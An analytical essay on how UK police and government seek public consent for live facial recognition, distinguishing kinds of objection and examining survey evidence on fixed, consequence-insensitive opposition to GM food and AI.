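# Informed consent and fixed opposition in public engagement on AI

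## What institutions ask for when they seek public consent to an AI use

Public engagement on AI is any organised way of asking people about a decision to use an AI system, such as a consultation, a survey, a public meeting, or a longer exercise in which residents study the matter before giving a view. Police forces, ministries and companies use it when a system will affect many people who never asked for it. For example, on 5 November 2026 Avon and Somerset Police (2026), a force in the west of England, announced that it would start using live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. It planned the first deployment for Bath on 25 November. Before the announcement, Clare Moody, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, had brought together community leaders, academics and residents.

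By Moody's account, they discussed how the technology should be governed and shaped the scrutiny arrangements for it. Someone who thought the police should not scan faces at all could presumably say so, but the discussion was about the terms of use. Official guidance leans the same way. The College of Policing's professional guidance for forces, *Live facial recognition* (LFR), calls for continuing community engagement "to promote the use of LFR and address concerns". A force that follows this wording talks to a public it hopes to persuade. Institutions that "seek consent" may want permission, advice on conditions, help with oversight, or a chance to explain a decision they have more or less made. How much effect a resident's refusal can have depends on which of these the institution wants.

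### How live facial recognition works

A deployment begins with a watchlist. Officers assemble photographs of the people they are looking for, and software turns each face into a set of numbers called a biometric template. Under the College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022), forces may include suspects, people wanted by the courts, and people barred from the place by bail conditions. They may also include people who have done nothing wrong, including missing people at increased risk and, by exception, victims and possible witnesses, such as bystanders whom CCTV shows near a knife attack.

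Cameras, often on a van, then film an area that the police call the zone of recognition. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on London's policy, set out what happens next, and neither side disputed it. The software finds each face, makes a template from it and compares that template with the ones on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score exceeds a number that the police set beforehand, the system sends an alert. If none does, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once, and officers watching the footage see only a blurred face. (The footage itself may stay on file for up to 31 days.)

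Raising that preset number, the match threshold, means fewer innocent people trigger alerts but more people on the list walk past unnoticed. The news site Futurescot reported that Andy Day, who authorises deployments for the Metropolitan Police in London, put false alerts at about one in every 35,000 faces, compared with the one in 6,000 the force had expected from laboratory tests.

Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), an officer reviews the two images after an alert and decides whether to approach the person. The alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or a detention. The check is worth having, but it depends on officers' willingness to reject a match. In February 2024, near London Bridge, a facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with a man on the watchlist who turned out to be his brother. Holgate and Farbey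 record that officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

A passer-by cannot refuse at any point in this sequence. The software has to scan a face to check it against the watchlist, so it would have already done what an unwilling person objects to before it could identify them as unwilling. An opt-out register would not help, because the cameras would have to recognise the people on it in order to leave them alone, and people wanted by the police would have a strong reason to sign up. Officers could not ask everyone in person either, because too many people pass the cameras. *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that Cambridgeshire Police scanned about 56,000 faces in their first operations, in Peterborough. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG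 TO US* (McMillan, 2026) gives the exact count as 56,534 over two six-hour operations, an average of more than one face a second, and reports that the scans produced ten alerts.

A person can refuse by staying away. Avon and Somerset Police place their signs outside the zone of recognition, so anyone who reads one in time can take another street. A person could also cover their face with a scarf, since the College of Policing notes that officers normally have no power to make people remove clothing simply because they are passing the cameras. Staying away is a limited form of refusal, because it means giving up the use of the street and isn't available to anyone who cannot see the sign. British Transport Police acknowledge this difficulty for blind passengers.

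In a YouGov survey of 4,109 UK adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), 46 per cent thought the public should be able to consent to or opt out of facial recognition, and 28 per cent disagreed. Among the 29 per cent who were uncomfortable with police use, 62 per cent gave the lack of any such choice as a reason. The figures are seven years old, and use of the technology has grown considerably since. But better software would not resolve that complaint, and a police force that cannot ask people individually can only seek their consent collectively.

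### The instruments, and what each can show

The simplest instrument is an open consultation, which anyone may answer. For example, in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office invited professional bodies, interested groups and the wider public to reply between December 2025 and February 2026, before the UK government decided to legislate. Consultations are good at collecting reasons, including ones officials had not thought of, but they cannot show how common those reasons are, because the respondents select themselves.

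In 2025, an open survey by Police Scotland found 49 per cent of respondents comfortable with live facial recognition and 48 per cent uncomfortable. Gordon McCreadie, the officer in charge of biometrics, warned that the result was not representative, because the police and interest groups had both shared the survey widely on social media and it was very hard to tell who had filled it in. Futurescot reported that an earlier independent survey had found 66 per cent in support. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from self-selection, since one survey asked about comfort and the other about support, and people can support a police tactic while feeling uncomfortable about it.

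A representative survey addresses the problem of who answers. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government's response to its consultation, draws on a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Home Office's 2025 research found 64 per cent in support and 11 per cent opposed, with a quarter in neither group. A police force can learn from such figures roughly how many people object, but much less about what kind of objection they have. Someone who thinks the police store every face and a lawyer who knows they do not can both tick "oppose". Many people also answer with little knowledge of the technology. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, only 5 per cent said they knew a lot about it, and nearly half knew nothing.

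To find out what would change people's answers, researchers use survey experiments, in which they randomly give respondents different information, wording or scenarios. Half might read that the police delete unmatched templates immediately, while the other half read nothing about deletion. Because respondents are assigned at random, any difference in support beyond sampling noise is the effect of that sentence. The Scottish survey did not use separate random groups. Comfort rose from 49 to about 60 per cent when its questions named a purpose, such as finding missing people at transport hubs. The purpose may have reassured people, or a run of questions about missing people, sexual violence and terrorism may have put them in a different frame of mind. Separate random groups would have helped to show which explanation was right.

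Even a well-run experiment only measures effects on groups. Each respondent sees one version, so the researcher never observes the same person both with and without the information. A five-point rise in support might mean that the information persuaded five people in a hundred, or that it persuaded ten and put off five others. Someone who wasn't persuaded by one sentence might also have been persuaded by a different one. This seriously limits what an institution can learn about whether a particular objector could be satisfied.

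A mini-public gives up numbers for time. Organisers choose a group of citizens by lot or quota so that it resembles the population, and the members learn about the issue and discuss it before they give a view. What comes out is opinion with some knowledge behind it and reasons attached. By then, however, the members are no longer typical. Their neighbours have not spent two weekends on the subject and may not feel bound by what the group concluded, and a good deal rests on who wrote the briefing. (The public dialogue that the Home Office ran beside its survey had another aim. It sought out under-represented groups on purpose, so nobody should read it as a miniature of the country.)

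If the members answer the same questions before and after the discussion, the mini-public becomes a deliberative poll. Ideally, a control group that does not deliberate answers them too, so that organisers can separate the effect of the event from the effect of news coverage at the time. They still cannot easily tell whether the briefing, the experts or the other members changed people's answers. This is the most promising instrument for sorting objections, because it follows the same individuals over time and records who still says no after hearing the case. It does not show whether those people would accept the use with a safeguard that nobody offered them.

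### Medical consent and the town centre

The word "consent" carries expectations from medicine. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, lists five requirements. The doctor must disclose adequate information. The patient must be competent to understand it and must actually understand it. The decision must be voluntary, free of coercion and deception. Finally, the patient must agree, which means something only if they had a real option to refuse. The patient may also withdraw consent at any time, and consent can become void if circumstances change and nobody tells the patient.

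Disclosure is the part of informed consent that applies best to a whole public. A police force can publish its policy, its error rates and the dates of its deployments. But in medicine, disclosure also includes the alternatives, as *Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* explains for clinical trials. British Transport Police require the authorising officer to consider whether a less intrusive method, such as door-to-door enquiries, would work instead. Residents would need the same comparison, which is hard to fit into a survey question.

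Public engagement can only partly meet the requirement that people understand what they are consenting to. A doctor can check whether a patient has followed the explanation, but a police force cannot do this for a whole city. The few dozen members of a mini-public may understand the proposal while most of the town does not. Competence is less of a worry because institutions can reasonably presume it in adults, but facial recognition cameras also scan children. The College of Policing warns that the technology has more trouble telling young children apart, which may lead to more false alerts against them, but the Home Office and the Ada Lovelace Institute both surveyed only adults. A parent can usually consent to a child's hospital treatment, but nobody gives consent for a child scanned on the high street.

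Voluntariness comes apart into two things that medicine keeps together. Residents answer the survey freely, and then the cameras scan them whatever they answered.

That leaves refusal, which individuals can no longer exercise and which the public can exercise collectively only if the institution would drop or change its plan on hearing a no. McCreadie insisted that the outcome of the Scottish exercise was not "pre-determined", which at least leaves that possibility open. A meeting about oversight arrangements does not clearly leave it open. Even where a majority could stop the cameras, a resident in the minority has no veto, and whether her neighbours' consent can stand in for hers is a question for theories of collective consent. It is even less clear how consent could be withdrawn. The Metropolitan Police began with vans, tried cameras on street furniture in Croydon, and plan to have them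 across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, as the trade paper Computer Weekly reported. A surgeon who changed an operation that much would have to ask again, but it is far less clear when a city's earlier consent stops applying.

### Discounting an objection

Refusals in medicine can rest on mistakes too. *Autonomy of the child in the South African context* applies the same elements to informed refusal as to informed consent. A doctor who suspects a misunderstanding can explain again, but a competent patient makes the final decision, so the doctor doesn't need to judge the patient's reasons. In a public engagement exercise, no single refusal decides the outcome. Officials weigh refusals against support, and they soon start to wonder which refusals should count.

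An institution discounts an objection when it gives it less weight, whether by not engaging with it, leaving it out of the count, or weighing it less in the decision. An objection that is counted in full but outvoted has not been discounted. In Croydon, local councillors complained that the Metropolitan Police decided on permanent cameras there without any community engagement, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon*. If the councillors are right, this is an example of not engaging with objections.

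Leaving objections out of the count can look like routine analysis. Suppose that of 100 residents, 50 support the cameras, 30 would accept them with stricter limits, and 20 would oppose them on any terms. If a force excludes the 20 on the grounds that they had made up their minds before anyone asked, it can report 62.5 per cent support instead of 50.

Giving some views less weight is harder to detect, because it happens in somebody's judgement. Police Scotland spent a year in a "national conversation" with 26 organisations, several of them leading critics of the technology. Futurescot reported that Steve Johnson, an assistant chief constable, acknowledged the conversation's importance but called its audience "limited". He said the force had to consider all 5.5 million people in Scotland, including those whose relatives might go missing tomorrow. He may have been discounting the critics' views,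 or he may have been making a fair point, since 26 organisations are not the whole population. He also mentioned people in the street who might object to the police using their images.

Two residents might both tick "oppose" for different reasons. One believes that the police keep a record of every face, and she would drop her objection if she learned that the software deletes unmatched templates at once. The other knows about the deletion but holds that the police have no business checking people they do not suspect. His opposition is *fixed*, meaning that no information, safeguard or discussion within the force's power would change his mind. The force has an interest in telling them apart, because it can answer her objection and may be tempted to stop listening to him, even though hers is the objection that rests on a mistake. Can the force tell them apart with the instruments it has, and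 if so, may it give either objection less weight?

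## Kinds of objection: uninformed, conditional, distrustful, principled and fixed

The resident who thinks the police keep a record of every face has an *information-dependent objection*. It rests on a factual belief, and she would drop it if she stopped believing that. So does someone who opposes facial recognition only because they believe the software misidentifies Black people more often than white people. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, a trade body's summary of the UK government's proposals, reports that recent tests by the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences in performance by age, gender or ethnicity "at current police settings". If that person believed the result, they would no longer object.

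They might also notice the last four words. A force can change its match threshold, and the software might then perform less evenly. Someone who said "only if the law fixes the setting" would hold a *conditional objection*, an objection to a use as proposed that would lapse if the institution adopted stated limits or safeguards. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, put much of its case in this form in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. It asked for a short list of legitimate purposes written into legislation, independent authorisation, and a truly independent oversight body.

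A *trust-based objection* concerns the institution that would run the system, whatever the system's design. A *principled objection* is that the use is wrong in itself, for instance because it violates a right. The resident who thinks the police have no right to check people they do not suspect objects on principle.

"Fixed" predicts how a person would respond to offers, most of which nobody has made, while the other four terms describe the person's grounds for objecting. Opposition on any of these grounds can turn out to be fixed. For example, a woman may be happy for the police to scan crowds but not want them to scan her. An opt-out would satisfy her, but no force can offer one with live cameras. Although her request is modest, her opposition is as fixed as that of someone who thinks the whole practice is wrong.

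People also hold several objections at once. A man might believe that the police store images of his face, distrust his local force, and think mass scanning is wrong anyway. If the force corrects his mistaken belief about storage, he still votes no because of his other two objections, so his vote doesn't show that he misunderstood the correction.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

*Prior opposition* is opposition that a person held before the engagement began. Officials can wrongly infer from it that the person did not know the facts. The organisations that answered the Home Office's consultation at length had presumably formed their views beforehand, after a good deal of reading. Being uninformed also does not make a person's objection information-dependent, because plenty of people are wrong about how a system works and would object just as much if they understood it correctly.

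A principled objection need not be fixed, because an institution can offer discussion, and people sometimes change their minds about right and wrong. Someone might come to think that a scan lasting a fraction of a second does not violate the right they had in mind. Fixed opposition also need not be principled, as the example of the woman who wants an opt-out shows.

How strongly someone objects is also different from how fixed the objection is. A shopkeeper may be furious about a police camera van that parks outside his door every Saturday, but content once it moves across the road. His neighbour may say calmly that she would rather the police did not use such vans, and keep saying so whatever they offer. A survey with a box for "strongly oppose" picks out the shopkeeper, even though his objection is conditional.

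A fixed objection can still be reasoned. Most people would presumably refuse police cameras in hospital changing rooms, however many thieves the cameras caught. No leaflet would change their minds, because their reason doesn't depend on anything a leaflet could report, but it would be odd to say they hadn't thought about it. A vague unease with no reason behind it, by contrast, may disappear at the first explanation.

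For a police force deciding what to do next, the most important of these distinctions are whether the objector knows how the system works and whether anything on offer would change their mind.

| | Something on offer would change their mind | Nothing on offer would change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | A resident who has read the force's policy and would accept the cameras if the watchlist held only people wanted by the courts | A lawyer who knows that the software deletes unmatched templates and holds that the police may not check people they do not suspect |
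| Uninformed | A woman who thinks the police keep every face and would drop her objection on learning that they do not | A man who thinks the police keep every face and takes any police statement to the contrary for a lie |

The man in the bottom right is easy to mistake for someone who is merely uninformed. His belief is false, but the force is the wrong body to correct it. Even people who accept the same fact may remain divided. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes interviews by Ziosi and Pruss about an algorithm for predicting crime in Chicago. Community groups used the evidence of its bias to argue for liberation and healing, while public officials used it to reaffirm existing power structures. The paper also cites work by Haque and colleagues on a crime-mapping tool, in which community members were more likely than experts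 to question why anyone wanted the tool at all, a question that better accuracy figures would not have answered.

### Hard cases

Lawyers who object on "rights grounds" can mean different things, so the lawyer in the table, who seems the clearest case of fixed opposition, may not be one. Some think a check without suspicion is wrong in every case. Others think it disproportionate, and since judging proportionality involves weighing an intrusion against what it achieves, they cannot ignore the benefits altogether. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* contains elements of both positions. The civil liberties group calls the use of facial recognition "in and of itself, a disproportionate interference with an individual's rights" and wants broad prohibitions. It then says that any exceptional use should be for law enforcement only, with an independent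 body able to approve or refuse any request.

Perhaps Statewatch's objection is principled but gives way when the stakes are high enough, or perhaps its terms are meant to limit the damage. A person who says "don't do this, but if you must, get permission first" has not agreed to it being done with permission. The same doubt applies to the joint letter from digital rights groups that Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported in June, which listed the "minimum, necessary" protections for police facial recognition. An institution that treats such a list as the terms on which a group would drop its objection will overcount its conditional objectors. It would do better to ask the group directly whether it would still object if the government adopted every item.

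A man whom officers once stopped because of a false match might object to their force's cameras but accept the same cameras from another force. His objection is based on distrust, and the test for it is whether he would accept the same system under a different operator. He does not lack information, since he knows at first hand how officers behaved when the software was wrong. He may be generalising from one incident, and figures on how officers usually treat people after a false alert might reassure him, though probably not if the force compiled them. He may well be a fixed opponent for that force, but he is not one for a government that can change who runs the cameras or who oversees the people running them.

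A woman who says "never" may not have considered every case. Surveys try to detect *consequence-insensitive* opponents by asking, roughly, whether something should be banned however great its benefits and small its risks. Suppose she is asked this about police use of a system for finding people in a crowd, and has only pictured one that makes frequent mistakes. She might say yes because she thinks it doesn't work. If she then saw an accurate system, she might drop her objection, or she might realise that accuracy was never her worry and that a system able to find anyone frightens her more than one that cannot. Either way, her first answer was a poor guide to whether her opposition was fixed, and she could not have said so herself.

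The definitions should apply to supporters too. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months, and the Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the area compared with the previous year. A supporter might cite those figures. If he would back the cameras just as firmly had there been no arrests and a wrongful stop every day, the figures are not his reason and his support is fixed.

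Among the 100 residents imagined earlier, leaving out the 20 fixed opponents raised support from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If 20 of the 50 supporters were equally fixed and the force left them out too, support would return to 50 per cent (30 out of 60).

### Fixed relative to what is on offer

By definition, whether opposition is fixed depends on what is within the institution's power. Let O be the set of everything an institution could offer, including combinations of offers. A person's opposition is fixed relative to O if they would go on opposing the use under every member of O. A larger O can therefore turn fixed opponents into movable ones, but never the reverse. If a force can offer only a leaflet, almost everyone whose objection does not rest on a mistake will look fixed, and some of what the force calls stubbornness will result from how little it can offer.

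The set should contain everything the institution could do, even if it is unwilling to do some of it. If a police force could shorten its watchlist but prefers not to, its refusal does not show that the people asking for a shorter one have fixed objections.

National government can offer safeguards that no single police force can. In November 2026 the Home Office announced plans to require independent testing for bias and to create an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. To the man who assumes that police statements are lies, a watchdog that can take the police to court may matter more than leaflets. Nobody yet knows whether it will, since the watchdog is still a proposal.

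An offer of independent oversight may also fail because of when it is made. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (February 2026), the research project PROBabLE Futures pointed out that the government had launched its consultation alongside announcements about expanding live facial recognition. It urged ministers to reassure the public that they really intended independent oversight and that wider use was not a foregone conclusion. Trust strongly affects whether people accept surveillance, so the timing matters. Someone who thinks ministers have already decided will probably see the regulator as a way to sell that decision, and someone who distrusts ministers as much as the police has little reason to trust a regulator that ministers set up.

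### How people reason about uses of AI

These categories come from definitions, and real opinions might not divide so neatly. Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson (2023), in *Safety, privacy, or both*, used Q methodology to study how people's views of police AI relate to each other. In a Q study, a small number of people rank statements against each other, whereas an ordinary survey asks many people to rate them one by one. Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns of correlation, to group people whose rankings are alike.

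The 43 participants lived in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. Each received nine deliberately extreme statements and had to put one under "totally agree", two under "somewhat agree", three in the middle, two under "somewhat disagree" and one under "totally disagree". Interviewers asked them to explain their choices. The analysis produced five perspectives, which together covered every participant except one young Dutchman.

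| Perspective | People | Agreed most that | Disagreed most that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy First | 10 | it is fine to falsify personal information online, even if police AI becomes less accurate | police AI may monitor people online for safety, but never offline |
| Safety First | 7 | police AI may monitor people online for safety, but never offline | destroying facial recognition cameras is appropriate if they lead to biased over-policing |
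| Protective AI | 10 | people should stop behaving aggressively in crowds where police use AI | destroying facial recognition cameras is appropriate if they lead to biased over-policing |
| Not Me | 6 | they have a duty to put other people's safety first | it is fine to falsify personal information online, even if police AI becomes less accurate |
| Anti-surveillance | 9 | it is fine to ask friends and family never to post pictures of them | people who want to avoid the cameras must accept staying away from public spaces |

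Ezzeddine and colleagues named one group "Not Me" because it favoured police AI in general but preferred to keep its own data out of it, which is close to the position of the woman who wants an opt-out. The name is odd, because these people agreed most strongly with a duty to others. The Anti-surveillance group was the only one that leaned towards approving the destruction of cameras. But it also leaned towards accepting the duty to put other people's safety first, and the statement about destroying cameras applied only where they led to biased over-policing. Even the most hostile view in the study was therefore conditional, though the study had no statement on whether these people would accept cameras that caused no such bias.

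The study is good evidence that opposition to police AI takes several forms, but it cannot show how common each one is, because the researchers recruited women in Germany, people with cybersecurity experience in the Netherlands and people with a migration background in Britain, and nobody over 60. Settling on five perspectives was also partly the researchers' choice. One statistical rule favoured three, but that would have meant disregarding nine participants. The forced ranking also could not reveal fixed opposition. Everyone had to agree totally with something, so a person who rejected police AI outright and a person with mild doubts could submit identical rankings.

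Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, came closer to asking what would change people's minds. They recruited 197 people online and showed each of them five uses of AI, either in jobs, such as lawyer or primary school teacher, or in personal health. Participants said whether each system should be developed and why, then completed a sentence about when they would change their answer. A language model sorted the reasons into *cost-benefit* reasoning, about outcomes, and *rule-based* reasoning, about whether the act is right in itself. Its labels for this distinction agreed almost perfectly with human annotators' labels on a sample of 100 answers.

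Rule-based reasoning was associated with rejection and with greater confidence. It was most common for the AI schoolteacher, where it made up 30 per cent of explanations. Judging from the average score, 62 of the 100 people asked about the schoolteacher said no. For an AI that does IT support, about 17 said no, and Mun and colleagues classed only 8 per cent of explanations as rule-based. But at least 26 of the 62 people who opposed the schoolteacher must have argued from costs and benefits alone, since 64 of the 100 explanations were purely cost-benefit and only 38 people were in favour.

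The rule-based label also covers more than principled objections. Mun and colleagues' examples include a plainly moral objection, that having AI try to sell people things "is immoral", and a worry about "overreliance on AI", which sounds like a concern about a bad outcome. A person with that worry might well respond to evidence.

About 7 per cent of the answers on switching sides, from supporters and opponents together, named no condition. This is probably not an upper limit on fixed views, because the survey gave people an unfinished sentence ending in "if", which most people will complete. Someone who wrote that an AI could teach children if it had real human sympathy, for example, would have named a condition that no developer can currently meet. The ten uses also did not include policing, or anything like a camera that scans people who have not chosen to use it.

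Participants who reported a better understanding of AI ethics were less accepting of these systems, which complicates the idea that opponents simply know too little. Those who often used generative AI were more accepting. These are correlations, and people who are already wary may be more likely to read about ethics. Still, a force shouldn't assume that informed residents will be more accepting, because that may depend on what they are informed about.

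Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults about 100 uses of AI, 12 per person. For each use, participants ticked any of five qualities that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The researchers predicted each use's average rating from the share of people who ticked each quality, using a model fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variation between uses, compared with 69.6 per cent using risk and benefit alone.

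One of the 100 uses was AI that monitors public spaces for potential criminal activity. For uses by organisations, the fitted equation was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Of the people who rated this kind of monitoring, 45 per cent called it risky, 72 per cent saw a benefit, 19 per cent called it dishonest, 31 per cent called it unnatural, and 33 per cent thought it reduced accountability. From those shares, the equation predicts an average rating of 4.37. The actual average was 4.35, slightly on the acceptable side of neutral. The match is slightly weaker evidence for the equation than it appears, because this use was among the 40 that the researchers fitted it to. AI that watches public spaces for breaches of social norms scored only 3.42. People thought it was about as risky, but half as many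 saw any benefit.

Expected benefit seems to matter particularly for facial recognition. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that the belief that the technology improves security was an especially strong predictor of acceptance in every country compared, and that demographic factors mattered less. Publishing arrest figures may not be enough to win a police force acceptance, however, because people may see benefits in a technology because they already approve of it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people who accepted a use and people who rejected it broadly agreed on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed on which were beneficial (0.20). When the researchers averaged the two groups' perceptions, so that approval could not influence the ratings, the five qualities accounted for 46.6 per cent of the variation,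 which is still a lot but about half the headline figure.

Even the headline figure concerns averages. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. A police force could use the equation to predict that a camera scheme will score a little above 4 on average, but it could not tell whether most residents are lukewarm and might be persuaded either way, or whether the town is split between those who would give it a 7 and those who would give it a 1.

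## Fixed opposition: how surveys detect it and whether the test works

Surveys try to detect fixed opposition by asking opponents whether anything would change their minds. Psychologists' standard question is whether a practice "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They classify opponents who answer yes as consequence-insensitive. Most of the opponents surveyed about genetically modified food, and later about AI, said yes. Taken at face value, this means that a police force has little to gain by showing better arrest figures to most opponents of its use of AI. Several psychologists doubt that the answers should be read that way.

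### The question and its companions

The question comes from research on *protected values*, which some psychologists call sacred values. A person with a protected value refuses to trade it against other things, especially money. For example, many people think selling human organs should stay illegal even if a market would leave people better off on average. Baron and Spranca wrote the original survey items in 1997, and *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) adapted them for food.

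Surveys usually include two other statements alongside the main one. People count as *quantity insensitive* if they agree that allowing some of a practice is as wrong as allowing twice as much, because "the amount doesn't matter". They count as *universalist* if they agree that the practice would be wrong "even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong". For example, a quantity-insensitive opponent of live facial recognition would object to one camera van on one afternoon as much as to two. A universalist would object to the cameras even in a city whose residents had all welcomed them.

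A police force could learn from both answers that halving the number of deployments will not win over a quantity-insensitive opponent, and that publishing a poll of the neighbours will not win over a universalist. But the main question is only about benefits and risks, and a force can offer other things, such as a different operator or a judge's approval for each deployment. A man who would accept the cameras if a judge had to approve them might still say "prohibit them", because he was thinking of the cameras as police use them now, and the test would count him as immovable. It would also miss the woman who wants an opt-out, because she doesn't want the practice banned and would answer no. Being consequence-insensitive is therefore different from being a fixed opponent, even when everyone understands the question and answers honestly.

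### Genetically modified food

In the summer of 2013, Scott et al. recruited a sample of 1,022 Americans that matched the population on age, gender and income. They dropped 163 people who failed either of two attention checks, one of which asked whether they agreed that they would rather eat fruit than paper. The remaining 859 agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, starting with "I do not oppose this". Scott et al. sorted respondents by their answers to that statement and to another about prohibition.

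| Agrees with "I do not oppose this" | Agrees with prohibition whatever the benefits and risks | Classed as | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Supporter | 288 |
| No | No | Non-absolutist opponent | 149 |
| No | Yes | Absolutist opponent | 366 |
| Yes | Yes | Inconsistent, and excluded | 56 |

Without the inconsistent group, 515 of 803 people (64 per cent) were opponents, and 366 of those 515 (71 per cent) were absolutists, or about 45 per cent of the 803. Apparently, nearly half of Americans wanted genetic engineering banned regardless of what anyone might discover about it. The choice of test made little difference, since 80 per cent of participants gave the same answer to the questions on consequences, quantity and universalism.

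Scott et al. thought this explained why many Americans have firm opinions about genetic modification despite knowing very little about it. In an earlier true-or-false quiz on biotechnology, Americans averaged 60.8 per cent, when guessing would have earned them 50. People weighing risks against benefits with so little information ought to be unsure, but someone who thinks the practice is wrong in itself doesn't need the information. The absolutists were also more disgusted by stories about people eating modified food. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their disgust at 5.48 on average, compared with 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters.

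But the survey's design may have made opinions look firmer than they were. People could only agree or disagree, so someone who had never thought about the subject had to pick a side. The Home Office's research on facial recognition allowed a middle position, and a quarter of people took it.

The 56 inconsistent answers are a small part of the sample, but they came from 13 per cent of the 422 people who agreed with prohibition. These people had also said that they did not oppose the practice. "I do not oppose this" is a negative statement, so an opponent in a hurry could easily agree with it by mistake. A supporter who misread it in the same way would have disagreed with both statements and been counted as a non-absolutist opponent. Because those answers are consistent, the mistake would not be detected.

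The same people also answered the questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins. Absolutist opponents made up 72 per cent of the sample and 77 per cent of all those opposed. The share of absolutists among opponents was so similar for dolphins and tomatoes that the result is a little suspicious. Americans may hold protected values about both, or about three quarters of the people who oppose anything may agree with a strongly worded statement against it. Asking about a more mundane practice, such as a change to parking rules, would have helped to show which explanation was right.

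Later figures are higher still. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from three countries. Among opponents, 81.3 per cent were consequence-insensitive in the United States, 87.4 per cent in Germany and 93.1 per cent in France. The same researchers reported shares of the whole sample in a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*.

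| | Not opposed | Opposed, but not absolutely | Absolutely opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

These shares imply almost exactly the percentages in the 2025 paper, so both probably come from the same data, and the paper probably describes opinion in 2019 or earlier.

Inbar and colleagues also found that the people who said "never" differed from other opponents. They were more likely to be quantity-insensitive and universalist, cared more about the issue, were less willing to eat the food, and were readier to campaign against it. These differences are good evidence that their answers were more than noise, but weaker evidence that their opposition was fixed, because people who simply felt strongly would also show them. The shopkeeper with the police van outside his door, for example, might well campaign even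 though his objection is conditional.

### The same question about AI

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, including Inbar, applied these methods to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. Early versions of the paper reported two studies of four AI applications. The fullest version reports four studies and is the source of the figures here unless another version is mentioned.

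The researchers first measured how much moral language appeared in news headlines about AI, using a large collection of American media text from 2018 to 2024. The level was similar to that in headlines about genetically modified organisms and vaccines. According to another four-study version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the level surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Journalists write headlines, so this shows that AI had become a moral topic in the press, but it may not reflect what readers thought.

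In more direct surveys of representative samples of Americans, between 6 and 44 per cent of participants opposed AI outright, depending on the application, and most of these opponents were consequence-insensitive, quantity-insensitive and universalist. Since "most" means more than half, consequence-insensitive opponents made up between 22 and 44 per cent of the public for the application with the most opposition, and at most 6 per cent for the one with the least. Even 6 per cent may be too high, because a two-study version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth application.

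Even if most opponents would never change their minds, they could therefore still be a small part of the population. Michael Inzlicht, another of the researchers, stressed in August that people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud, when he introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). The group might be smaller for live facial recognition than for many other uses. The Home Office's research found that 11 per cent of people opposed it. If the share of these opponents who are insensitive to consequences were between half and the French figure for food, they would make up roughly 6 to 10 per cent of adults. This is only a guess, because attitudes to food may be a poor guide to attitudes to policing.

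Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also asked whether people have a separate view of each application or one view of AI. They used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a small number of unobserved traits could explain the correlations between people's answers. A model with a single trait fitted best, which means that someone who condemned AI art, for example, would also tend to condemn legal AI. The researchers concluded that people's answers reflect a general moral sentiment about AI rather than an assessment of what each application might do.

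That conclusion goes somewhat further than the statistics support. Some people tend to agree with strongly worded statements whatever the subject, and this habit alone could make their answers about different applications correlate. General distrust of the companies that build AI could have the same effect, and this is a trust-based objection that need not involve any moral rule. Whatever the common trait is, people still distinguish between uses, since opposition ranges from 6 to 44 per cent. A police force should not assume that a resident who says "never" to AI art would say the same about its cameras.

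Participants who moralised AI typically gave practical reasons when explaining their views. The researchers suspect that these participants felt AI was wrong and then looked for respectable arguments. But the practical reasons could equally have been their real ones, and "never" an exaggeration. If the researchers are right, a force that relies on residents' stated reasons will mistake some principled objections for information-dependent ones. For example, it might correct a resident's belief about error rates and find that she then objects to the cost.

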